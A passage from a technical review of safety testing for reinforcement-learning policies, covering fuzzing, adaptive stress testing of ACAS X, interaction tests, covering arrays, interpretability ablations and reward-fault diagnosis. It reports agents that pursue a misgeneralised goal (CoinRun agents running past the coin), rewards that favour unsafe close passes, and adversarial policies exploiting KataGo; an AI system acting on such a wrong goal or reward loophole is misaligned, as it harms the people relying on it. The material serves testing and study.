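In *Space Invaders*, the archive's tests led policies through about 31 different observations per test, compared with about 2 for a simple list of the 2,500 hardest tests. In *Breakout*, the archive did slightly worse than the list, with 12 observations against 14. The result depends on how engineers define the cells, because the search does not select for variety in anything the definition leaves out.

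Betten and colleagues also ran other policies on the test cases in which MDPFuzz had made a single policy fail. In *Breakout*, 20 similarly strong policies failed these tests about 24 per cent of the time, while in *Space Invaders* they failed 88 per cent of the time. Failures can therefore be specific to one trained network. After retraining a policy, testers should search for new failures as well as rerun the old tests.

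### Starting with the hardest cases

Engineers often know before testing which conditions make a task difficult. A pole is harder to balance if it starts at a steep angle, and a spacecraft is harder to land if it starts with a strong push. Lin and colleagues use this knowledge in Prior Random Testing (PRT), which tests the hardest conditions early and then spreads its tests evenly over the rest.

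PRT places each new test as far as it can from the nearest earlier one. Suppose testers can set the wind between 0 and 20 m/s and have already tried 0, 2, 6 and 14. A test at 20 would be 6 m/s from the nearest earlier test, while a test at 10, in the middle of the largest gap, would be only 4 m/s away. PRT therefore chooses a value at or near 20, and then one near 10. This rule favours the ends of each range, where the hardest conditions often are. If they are in the middle, the engineer tells the program to swap the middle and the ends.

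When there are several settings, PRT first chooses a value for the one with the largest gap. It then considers only the earlier tests with similar values for that setting, finds the largest gap among them in the remaining settings, and repeats the process until every setting has a value.

Lin and colleagues compared PRT with other methods on four simulated tasks, using policies that failed fewer than 0.5 per cent of random tests. The table gives the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 searches.

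| Task | How reward relates to failure | PRT | Random | MDPFuzz | Quality-diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Every passing run earns the same | 63 | 492 | 2,341 | 1,617 |
| Land a spacecraft | Some safe landings earn little | 70 | 533 | 616 | 567 |
| Drive a weak car out of a valley | Reward falls near the failures | 444 | 2,177 | 96 | 656 |
| Make a humanoid robot walk | Some failures lie among high rewards | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,789 |

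PRT needed fewer tests than random testing on every task. Its advantage over quality-diversity search on the humanoid robot was not statistically significant. In the valley, the engineers had expected failures near the lowest point, but the failures were further up the slope. MDPFuzz found one much sooner.

MDPFuzz's figure of 96 makes the method look better than it is, though, because it excludes the 2,000 passing runs that the method needed as seeds. The policy failed 56 of 100,000 random tests, so someone collecting those seeds by random testing would have about a two in three chance of seeing a failure while doing so.

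PRT suits settings that have known limits and a clear connection to difficulty, and cases where each test takes substantial resources. On each of three tasks, Lin and colleagues mapped the failures of three policies, each trained with a different algorithm. Whatever the algorithm, many failures formed solid blocks where the researchers had predicted. Others were scattered elsewhere, and only evenly spread tests could find them.

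### A comparison over 12 hours

Kang and colleagues compared random testing with five other methods, including a version of MDPFuzz without the statistical model and a quality-diversity method they call QDFuzz. CureFuzz favours situations that a neural network predicts badly, on the assumption that these are new. SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if it resembles previous runs. G-Model trains a generative model on normal test cases, then uses it to produce unusual ones.

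Each method had 12 hours in each of three environments: the valley car, a two-legged robot on rough ground (BipedalWalker) and CARLA. The researchers repeated every experiment with five random seeds. They counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy passed the same test. The second policy failed none of the random tests on the two simpler tasks and failed 2.5 per cent of those in CARLA.

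They also grouped the crashes by the robot's or car's path and counted the groups. The table gives averages for the two harder environments.

| Method | BipedalWalker: tests run | BipedalWalker: unique crashes | BipedalWalker: behaviour clusters | CARLA: unique crashes | CARLA: behaviour clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 444,764 | 8,026 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 13.0 | 291 | 2.0 |
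| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 140 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 2.0 | 188 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 2.0 | 77 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in all three environments. Speed explains much of the difference on BipedalWalker, where random testing ran 60 times as many tests as SeqDivFuzz. SeqDivFuzz spends a lot of time comparing runs, and it discards seeds so readily that it ran out within eight hours.

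When each test is slow or expensive, the proportion of tests that fail matters more than the total number of failures. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz had the highest proportion, with crashes in 5.6 per cent of its tests, compared with 3.3 per cent for MDPFuzz and 1.8 per cent for random testing. A team testing a real robot might therefore prefer QDFuzz, although MDPFuzz found 63 per cent more crashes in the same time.

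The CARLA ranking is less certain because MDPFuzz's count varied greatly between the five repetitions, averaging 291 with a standard deviation of about 160.

A high crash count can also overstate how much a search has covered. Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as different if either the starting state or the path differs, so 291 unique crashes may include many near-copies. MDPFuzz's crashes in CARLA fell into only 2.0 clusters, which seems to be the lowest possible score, since no method scored lower in any environment. G-Model found about a third fewer crashes, but they fell into 10.4 clusters. On BipedalWalker, though, G-Model also scored only 2.0, and plain random testing found more kinds of crash than MDPFuzz.

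Varied starting conditions do not guarantee varied failures. The crashes SeqDivFuzz found on BipedalWalker came from 8.0 clusters of starting conditions but fell into only 2.0 clusters of behaviour.

The seeds that led to crashes barely overlapped between methods in any of the environments, so no method came close to finding them all. Kang and colleagues recommend combining a fast method such as MDPFuzz with one that searches for varied failures, such as QDFuzz. They also used the crashes to train monitors that predict failure and to retrain policies, though the retraining had mixed results.

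### Why a low reward is a poor guide

MDPFuzz treats a low return as a sign of danger. *MDPFuzz* gives the example of driving policies, which lose reward when they collide, run a red light or break the speed limit. The approach is reasonable if the reward penalises the failures testers are looking for. A reward fault is a failure that the reward favours or does not penalise, so a search for low returns tends to move away from it.

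The three drone flights described earlier show how this happens. Flight B kept 0.40 metres from the tree and earned 92 points, while flight A passed at 0.10 metres and earned 95. Suppose a fuzzer alters B's starting state and this produces flight A. The return rises, so the fuzzer drops the new start unless the run looks unfamiliar. If the alteration instead produces flight C, which missed its target but stayed 0.40 metres from the tree, the return falls to 40 and the fuzzer keeps the new start. Over many rounds, the search concentrates on failed deliveries rather than close passes.

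If testers wrote the oracle separately from the reward, it can still record flight A as a failure, so a reward-guided search may find a reward fault by chance. If the reward is also the oracle, the search won't record flight A as a failure even if it reaches it. Kang and colleagues describe a fuzzer, AgentFuzz, that marks a run as failed when its total reward is below a preset threshold. Any threshold that passes flight B would also pass flight A.

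Lin and colleagues identify a different weakness, which affects even a correct reward. A well-trained policy earns a high return almost everywhere, so the return gives the search little guidance. In the pole-balancing task, every passing run earned exactly 500 points, whether the pole stayed upright easily or nearly fell. MDPFuzz needed almost five times as many tests as random testing to find a failure there.

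Both problems have the same remedy, which is to guide the search with a measure of safety that does not depend on the training reward. For each hazard, engineers can write a margin that shrinks as the hazard approaches and becomes negative when it occurs. For the drone, the margin could be

m = (smallest distance to a tree during the flight) − 0.25 metres.

Flight B has a margin of 0.15 and flight A a margin of −0.15, so a search for low margins would keep A. Each hazard needs its own margin. For the car on the ramp, a suitable measure would be the longest time any vehicle stands still. Fuzzers and quality-diversity methods can use such a margin in place of the return without any other change.

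Random testing and PRT do not use the reward, but they need an oracle that covers the hazard. PRT's preference for difficult conditions is less helpful for finding reward faults, which can occur when the task is easy. The drone passed too close to the tree in still air, and a search that started with the strongest winds would test still air late.

Testers can also search directly for runs that combine a high return with a negative margin, as flight A does.

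### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a second agent learns to make the tested policy fail. At each step, it chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's movement. The tested policy does not learn during the test.

An agent that could choose any disturbance would find many useless failures. An oncoming car can always swerve into the policy's lane at the last moment, and no policy could avoid it. The agent therefore looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give it this reward:

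- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure;
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the system came to failing;
- log p(x | s) at every other step, where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the agent gets a higher reward for a likely sequence than for an unlikely one. Suppose two ten-step wind sequences both push a drone into a tree. One has nine ordinary steps with a probability of 0.5 each and one violent gust with a probability of 0.001. The other has ten fairly strong gusts with a probability of 0.2 each. The probability of the first sequence is about 2 in a million and that of the second about 1 in 10 million. Their log probabilities are −13.1 and −16.1, so the agent gets a higher reward for the sequence with the single violent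 gust. The bonus for a failure has to be large enough that any failure scores higher than a likely but harmless run.

The miss distance is the kind of safety measure that reward-guided fuzzing lacks. The formula does not use the tested policy's training reward, so the agent can search for failures that this reward favours.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, describe how to apply adaptive stress testing to a neural network that balances a pole on a cart while the second agent pushes the cart. In their driving example, the second agent controls a pedestrian at a crossing and the errors in the car's sensors. They say engineers can use the most likely failure to see what to repair and to set an upper limit on the probability of any other single failure path.

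That limit holds only if the agent has found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues warn that the search can end on a less likely one. The method also needs accurate models of everything in the scene. It suits sequential tasks with rare failures, where engineers have a good simulator and know roughly how likely each disturbance is.

### Near-collisions in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace the older TCAS. ACAS X is not a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but the search does not depend on how the tested system works. The researchers had ACAS X only as a compiled program and could not read its internal state.

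Every aircraft in the simulated encounters carried ACAS X. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction. Pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction and three seconds to respond to later ones. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The miss distance was the smallest distance between the aircraft.

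The second agent used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates an encounter many times, records which early disturbances led to high scores, and tries those more often while still exploring others. Because the agent could not read or set the state of ACAS X, it chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. Reusing the same seeds reproduced the encounter.

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Lee and colleagues also tried ordinary random simulation on the two-aircraft encounters, with the same amounts of computing time, and found none. The encounters began with aircraft on conflicting paths and the search steered them towards a collision, so the search results are not failure rates. In a separate set of about 6 million simulated encounters, the rate of near-collisions with a later version of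 ACAS X was about 1.7 in 10,000, a fifth lower than with TCAS. When the search found nothing, a near-collision may have been impossible or just hard to find.

Several failures depended on timing. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. The pilot then began to climb as instructed, but was by then below the other aircraft. In other cases, a pilot briefly did the opposite of the instruction or suddenly moved towards another aircraft just before the two aircraft passed each other.

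Lee and colleagues considered most of these encounters extremely unlikely in practice. They thought the sudden manoeuvres were even rarer than the model predicted, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful. Earlier instructions from ACAS X could prevent some of these failures but would also produce more unnecessary alerts, so the designers have to decide which risk to accept.

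The encounters with three aircraft exposed a more serious problem. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. If one of three aircraft receives conflicting messages, it normally stays level while the others fly around it. In some of the failures, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they continued to converge without gaining vertical separation. Every component did what its designers intended, but the coordination that worked for pairs still failed. The development team already knew about this weakness and was working on it.

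A variant of the method compares two systems by running them in parallel and searching for encounters in which only one fails. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting situations for failures of each system alone. They found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 on which only TCAS did. Some of the 28 occurred because ACAS X alerts later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Engineers can compare a policy before and after retraining in the same way, to search for failures that only the new version has.

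Lee and colleagues rarely found a near-collision with a single cause. In the encounter where the aircraft crossed during the pilot's delay, they were also turning towards each other, and one of them had changed its vertical speed twice before the first instruction. The recorded path shows that these events together led to a near-collision, but a tester would have to rerun the encounter with some of them removed to find out which were necessary.

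## Testing combinations and tracing them to learned features

To find out which of several conditions a failure needs, testers can set the suspected conditions themselves, first separately and then together.

### The interaction contrast

Suppose testers suspect that a delivery drone fails when strong wind coincides with a noisy laser scanner. They fly the same route with neither condition, with wind alone, with noise alone and with both. If f is the proportion of flights that fail, the interaction contrast is

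f(both) − f(wind) − f(noise) + f(neither).

This is the calculation from the earlier braking example, with failure rates instead of braking force. The invented results below show how it works.

| | Accurate scanner | Noisy scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Still air | 0 | 0.05 |
| Strong wind | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The contrast is 0.45 − 0.10 − 0.05 + 0 = 0.30. If the separate effects were additive, 15 of every 100 flights with both conditions would fail. In this example 45 fail, so the combination accounts for the other 30.

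The estimate carries the random error of all four rates. With n flights in each cell, its standard error is the square root of the sum of f(1 − f)/n over the four cells, where f is the rate in each cell. The standard error here is about 0.14 with 20 flights per cell and about 0.04 with 200. A 95 per cent interval then runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.57 with 80 flights in total, which is barely enough to establish that there is an interaction, and from 0.21 to 0.39 with 800, which gives a fair idea of its size.

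Even the interval for the smaller test is too narrow, because the formula uses a failure rate of exactly zero when there are 0 failures in 20 flights. A drone that fails one flight in ten still has a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 in a row. Testers can usually reduce the error by running all four versions from the same starting states with the same random events, so that chance affects them similarly.

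Senczyszyn and colleagues tested strong wind and the tree cluster only in separate trials, so nobody can calculate this contrast from their drone study.

### Differences or odds

Whether two conditions interact can depend on how testers measure failure. When failures are rare, adding the two failure rates gives a good estimate of the combined rate. If wind ruins 10 per cent of flights and noise independently ruins 5 per cent, 85.5 per cent (0.90 × 0.95) survive both and 14.5 per cent fail, close to the sum of 15 per cent. But if each condition independently ruins 60 per cent of flights, 84 per cent would fail, while the sum is 120 per cent. The contrast would be −0.36 even though neither condition changes the effect of the other.

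Statistical models often use log-odds, the logarithm of f/(1 − f), which never leads to a predicted rate below 0 or above 1. On this scale, no interaction means that the conditions multiply the odds of failure. The table's baseline rate of 0 has no finite log-odds, so the analyst has to assume a small positive rate, and the answer depends heavily on it:

- If the true baseline is 1 failure in 100, the log-odds scale predicts that 37 per cent of flights with both conditions will fail. The observed 45 per cent is worse than predicted.
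- If the true baseline is 1 in 200, the prediction is 54 per cent, and 45 per cent is better than predicted.

Two hundred baseline flights are too few to distinguish these rates reliably. The difference in rates is usually more useful for a safety decision, because it measures the extra failures people would experience. Log-odds suit models with many conditions or high failure rates. Testers should choose the scale before they see the results, so that they cannot pick the one that gives the answer they prefer. An effect that changes direction, such as noise that causes failures in still air but prevents them in wind, counts as an interaction on both scales.

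### Covering arrays

Engineers can use a two-by-two test when they already suspect two particular conditions. Otherwise, they have to try many combinations. Eight factors, such as wind speed, payload and scanner noise, with five levels each give 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. Running each combination once would take 81 days at the speed of Kang and colleagues' driving simulations.

If a failure needs only two particular settings, engineers can search for it with far fewer runs. Eight factors with five settings each make 28 pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of settings, for a total of 700. Each run covers 28 of these, one for each pair of factors. A covering array, which is a set of runs that includes every pair of settings at least once, needs at least 25 runs. In practice it takes a few dozen, because some pairs have to repeat.

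A smaller array with three factors shows the principle:

| Run | Strong wind | Noisy scanner | Heavy parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

For any two columns, the four runs include all four combinations of yes and no. The full grid has eight runs, so the array takes half as many. But it leaves out the flight with strong wind, a noisy scanner and a heavy parcel, so it would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present. Covering every set of three settings in the larger problem would take at least 125 runs, because there are 7,000 such sets and each run covers 56.

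Pairwise coverage can also miss a failure that needs only two conditions. In the invented drone example, a single flight with wind and noise has a 55 per cent chance of success, while five such flights have only a 5 per cent chance of showing no failure. Another setting in the same run, such as a low flying speed, may also prevent the failure. The dangerous value may lie between two of the tested levels, or the danger may depend on timing, as when a gust arrives in the middle of a turn. The array also includes only the factors that someone listed.

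When a run fails, any of its 28 pairs could be responsible. If the simulator and policy are deterministic, engineers can rule out every pair that also appears in a successful run, since that pair alone is not enough to cause failure. They can then run two-by-two tests on the remaining pairs. If failures are random, one successful run is not enough to rule out a pair.

### Interactions that come from physics

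A large contrast from enough runs shows that two conditions interact in their effect on failure, but physics can produce this result even if learned features do not interact inside the network.

Suppose a drone's motors can supply 10 units of sideways thrust. Holding course in the wind takes 6 units, and steering around a tree takes another 6 in the same direction. The drone can do either alone, but doing both would take 12 units, so it hits the tree whatever policy controls it. The failure rate is 0 with neither the wind nor the tree, 0 with only one of them, and 1 with both, so the contrast is 1. An engineer would not find the cause by searching the network, because the failure comes from the motors' thrust limit.

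Flying a conventional controller through the same four conditions is a useful check. If its results show a similar contrast, the likely cause is the aircraft or the task. If it handles the combination well, a better policy could have done so too.

Engineers can also test the network without the aircraft, so that motor limits cannot affect the result. They give the network matched observations with neither condition, each condition alone, and both together, then calculate the contrast from its commands instead of from crashes. A large contrast shows that the policy's response to one condition depends on the other, but it doesn't show whether the network represents the conditions as two features.

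### Evidence from inside the network

To show that two learned features interact, engineers have to find both in the network's activations, the numbers its layers pass on. They also have to show that the policy uses both features and that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

Attribution divides one output of the network among its activations. A common method, integrated gradients, increases all the activations in a layer from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each one contributes along the way. For activation aᵢ and output F, the attribution is

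aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F(α·a)/∂aᵢ dα,

where α rises from 0 to 1. The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), so they account for the whole change in the output. This property also hides interactions. Suppose two features both have the value 1. One network adds half of each, F = 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₂, and another multiplies them, F = a₁ × a₂. The output is 1 in both networks, and the method attributes 0.5 to each feature in both, although only the second network has an interaction.

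A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from the policy's activations, for example whether the road is wet. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the policy may not use it.

Ablation tests whether the policy uses a feature by removing it and running the policy again. In the two networks above, removing one feature leaves an output of 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. Removing both completes the two-by-two test:

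F(intact) − F(without 1) − F(without 2) + F(without both).

This gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for the network that adds, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the network that multiplies.

Engineers could run the same test on the car from the earlier example, which brakes too gently for a stopped vehicle on a wet road. Its braking force is 30 per cent with both features intact. Suppose it rises to 60 per cent when they remove only the wet-road feature, falls to 10 per cent when they remove only the vehicle feature, and falls to 0 when they remove both. The contrast would be −40, the same as in the road tests, which would be good evidence that the interaction comes from these two features.

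Ablation can mislead when another part of the network duplicates the removed feature, or when removing it produces activations that later layers never received in training. Engineers should therefore use their explanation to predict new situations in which the policy will fail and similar ones in which it will succeed, then test those predictions. An explanation that fits only the failures they have already seen may fit by chance.

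### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts on the left, dodges obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then placed the coin at random. The agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end.

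Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but behaves as if it had a different goal. The reward function correctly rewarded only reaching the coin, but the training levels did not separate seeking the coin from running right, because both always led to the same place.

The number of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of this fault, because the agent will hit some by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a repeat of the experiment, the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50 per cent for an agent that cycled randomly through three rightward moves.

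Langosco and colleagues also tested which cue had replaced the coin. Their training algorithm, PPO, trains the policy alongside a critic that estimates future reward. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The test varied both stage and coin, and it showed no sign that they interacted.

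They then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs and went through it every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

These experiments show that the agent relied on the wrong cue, but not that features interacted, because moving the coin was enough to cause the failure. There would be an interaction if, for example, the agent sought the coin in open space but ignored it near a wall.

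Another of their experiments put two cues in conflict. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. It therefore gave more weight to colour than to shape. This is not evidence of an interaction either, because a network that added the two cues, with a larger weight on colour, would make the same choice.

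Results from more varied training support the diagnosis of a coverage gap. Placing the coin at random positions in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the fault. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, and the resulting agent found them anywhere in new levels.

### Removing one feature at a time

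In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined another CoinRun agent's network. The agent received one small image at a time, had no memory, and failed about 1 level in 200. Using attribution on a middle layer, they found features that responded to coins, enemies moving left, and stationary buzzsaws.

They analysed several failures step by step. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The agent drifted too far to the right and hit the saw when it came back into view. This failure needed both objects, but it happened because the enemy covered the saw in the image. An agent with no memory could not know that the saw was still there, even if its features worked perfectly.

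The network misread some images. It mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, which raised the estimated chance of success from 95 to 98 per cent for one time step. It also mistook the agent for a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so they explain mistakes in the critic's estimates but not failed levels.

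To test whether the agent really used the features, Hilton and colleagues edited the network. If v is the direction in the activations that corresponds to a feature, multiplying by

P = I − v·vᵀ/|v|²

removes that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Here I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing by itself. They tested the original network and two edited ones on 10,000 levels each. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

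| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Each edit mainly increased the kind of failure that Hilton and colleagues expected, which is strong evidence that the agent used both features. Enemies that changed direction may account for some of the extra collisions with enemies moving right. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent's rate of hitting them rose to 32.20 per cent of levels. Removing the buzzsaw feature produced only about two fifths of that increase, so the network must have had other ways to detect a saw.

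Hilton and colleagues did not report removing both features together, so the experiment does not test for an interaction. In the published figures, the two edited agents failed 13.05 and 6.09 per cent of levels from all causes, and the original failed 0.73 per cent. If the two edits acted independently, an agent with both should fail about 17.7 per cent. With 10,000 levels for each agent, the difference between the observed and predicted rates would have a standard error of only about 0.6 percentage points, so testing an agent with both edits could have revealed even a modest interaction.

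Their method also worked least well where interactions between features may be most common. They found clear features mainly in one of the five convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small areas of the image. Later layers seemed to respond to mixtures of object combinations, which the researchers found hard to interpret. When the network mistook the agent for a buzzsaw, most features received both positive and negative attribution. Hilton and colleagues suggest the features may have been interacting in unusually complicated ways.

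They had chosen a small network to make this work easier. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later study of an agent that collects keys in a maze, also used a small network, with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15. It is uncertain how well such methods work on the larger networks that engineers may want to use in a car or an aircraft.

### KataGo and the ring of stones

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Players take turns placing stones, and connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent captures the group by filling all of them.

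In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacking program won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7 per cent) when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Amateurs could beat the attacking program, so it had found a specific weakness in KataGo rather than learned to play Go well.

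The attacker leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99 per cent confidence for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the group.

Wang and colleagues traced the problem with pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring but left the best next moves, the winner and the safety of every group the same. But many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. In the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, an online post about the attack, KataGo's creator David Wu also reported that, across many positions, breaking the ring removed the error even if the stones inside stayed surrounded.

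The researchers then compared the network's activations. Layer 26 has 256 channels, each a separate map of the board. Two or three of them changed across the whole board when the ring was broken, but showed no unusual change when a similar swap was made in a ring that was already broken. This links the channels to the ring, but Wang and colleagues caution that the channels may not be the root cause. They do not report any test in which they removed or edited the channels.

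Wu thinks KataGo fails because it miscounts liberties. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between nearby points, so KataGo may have learned to count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works for a line or a branching group, but in a ring the total can go around and include the same liberties again, so a ring with 4 liberties might look as safe as a group with 8 or 12. Wu estimates that large rings occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of natural games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better rule. He was over 70 per cent confident that this explanation was broadly correct.

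Some later evidence fits his explanation. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a convolutional network with one that also had transformer blocks, which can relate distant points on the board directly. Both learned from a million human games. On 24 games from the cyclic attacker, adding the transformer blocks reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. But *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that cyclic attacks worked against retrained versions of KataGo and also against a Go program built on a vision transformer, so convolution is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

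KataGo's weakness is emergent in the sense used earlier, because every stone in the ring is ordinary and the danger comes from how the stones connect. But Wang and colleagues did not show that two learned features interact, and if Wu is right, one faulty counting rule is enough to explain the losses.

A test for an interaction could vary whether the ring is intact and whether the group is in danger, then edit the features that respond to each. Wang and colleagues examined one position with a safe ring, where the difference in the layer-26 channels was fainter than in positions with a doomed ring. These positions came from different games or were built by hand, so other differences between them could explain the result.

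### Hazard analysis down to the layers

Tracing even one error into a network took a lot of work in CoinRun and KataGo. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) instead extend hazard analysis to the network and its training before anyone observes a failure. Of the 31 papers they reviewed that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, 29 modelled only the system in operation, and none divided a learned component into smaller parts.

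The DeepSTPA method extends the control structure to include the stages of development, in which engineers prepare the simulator and reward, then train, evaluate and deploy the network. It also divides the network into layers and includes the information passing between them in the control structure. An analyst can then list unsafe control actions by the developers and inside the network, as well as by the finished controller.

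Qi and colleagues demonstrate this on an emergency brake controlled by a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action and usually picks the one with the highest estimate.

| Unsafe control action | Where it occurs |
|---|---|
| UCA-1: the reward function is incomplete | Preparation for training |
| UCA-2: a training setting is wrong | Training |
| UCA-3: the component does not give the correct braking signal | Operation |
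| UCA-4: a convolutional layer extracts too little information | Inside the network |
| UCA-5: the estimated reward of the best action differs from its true value | Inside the network |

UCA-1 is a useful addition because it treats writing the reward as a step that can cause a hazard, so the analyst has to ask which goals the developers might have left out. An analyst who applied ordinary STPA to the finished brake might identify only UCA-3, which describes the wrong signal without explaining it. UCA-5 is also realistic, since Polvara and colleagues found an error of this kind in their landing drone.

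The braking example does not show that DeepSTPA finds the causes of real failures, because Qi and colleagues did not run a trained braking system, reproduce a failure or change a layer to see whether the braking improved. They say DeepSTPA identifies hazards and causes "comprehensively" and STPA only "partially", but this is their own rating of the two analyses. They also rate DeepSTPA as slower and harder to use.

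Some of the resulting advice is too general to guide a repair. For UCA-5, the proposed causes include poor generalisation and rewards that arrive too rarely, and the remedies include more varied training data and extra shaping rewards. These are standard suggestions for almost any reinforcement learning project, and Knox and colleagues found that shaping rewards can introduce new faults. Another remedy is to store past experience and reuse it in training, but the brake's control structure already includes a buffer for this.

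Developers choose a network's layers when they design it, but features form during training and one layer can contain many of them, so dividing the network into layers does not identify its learned features either. The example lists each fault separately and has no entry for two features that work well alone but produce the wrong braking force together. An analyst could add one as a hypothesis, but engineers would still need to ablate both features together in a trained network to test it.

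## Finding the cause, retraining and retesting

Before engineers look inside a network for interacting features, they can check whether the training reward explains the failure. This ranking test needs only the reward function and two runs from the same starting point, the run that failed and a safe run that the same drone or car could have made. Engineers calculate the training return of each.

If the failing run scores at least as high as the safe run, there is a reward fault, because the training reward did not favor the safe run. If the safe run scores higher, there is a learning fault, because the policy failed even though the reward discouraged the failure.

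### The ranking test on a close pass

Suppose a delivery drone earns 100 points for reaching its target and loses 1 point for each time step. It flies a 40-step route that passes 0.15 metres from a tree, closer than the 0.25-metre limit. A human pilot then flies a 46-step route that stays 0.40 metres away. The close route scores 60 and the safe route scores 54, so the fault is in the reward function, and more training on the same reward would not help.

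The engineers add a penalty of 2 points for each step inside the limit. The drone spends three steps there, so the close route now scores 54, the same as the safe route, and the penalty is still too small. A penalty of 3 would give the safe route the higher total, but it may not be enough because training maximises the discounted return.

| Reward | Close route | Safe route | Which scores higher? |
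|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 54 | Close |
| Penalty of 2 per close step | 54 | 54 | Neither |
| Penalty of 3 | 51 | 54 | Safe |
| Penalty of 3, discount factor 0.99 | 27.1 | 26.6 | Close |
| Penalty of 4, discount factor 0.99 | 24.7 | 26.6 | Safe |

With discounting, the bonus for arriving is worth less if the drone arrives six steps later. If the close steps come halfway through the flight, the penalty has to exceed about 3.2 points per step. Engineers should therefore run the ranking test with the discount factor they used in training.

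A penalty of 4 still doesn't rule out every close pass. If the drone finds a 41-step route with only one close step, it scores 59 − 4 = 55 before discounting, which is again more than 54. Engineers cannot list every such route in advance, so they have to retrain the drone, look for new close passes and repeat the ranking test on those.

### Random outcomes and missing alternatives

Comparing two single runs can give the wrong answer when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose that, under the original reward, the drone hits the tree on 5 per cent of close passes. Each crash happens at step 20 and ends the flight with a score of −20. That is far below 54, so an engineer who compared only the crashed flight with the safe route would diagnose a learning fault. But the average return from the close route is

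0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × (−20) = 56,

which is higher than 54. The policy took a gamble that the reward favours until the crash risk exceeds 7.5 per cent. Engineers should therefore compare average returns over many flights, starting both routes from the same states with the same random events.

A fair test compares the failure with the highest-scoring safe run that anyone can find. A drone that hovers for 100 steps is safe but scores −100, and almost any failure scores higher than that. A diagnosis of a reward fault is therefore provisional, because someone may later find a safe run that scores higher than the failure. One safe run with a higher average return than the failure is enough to establish a learning fault.

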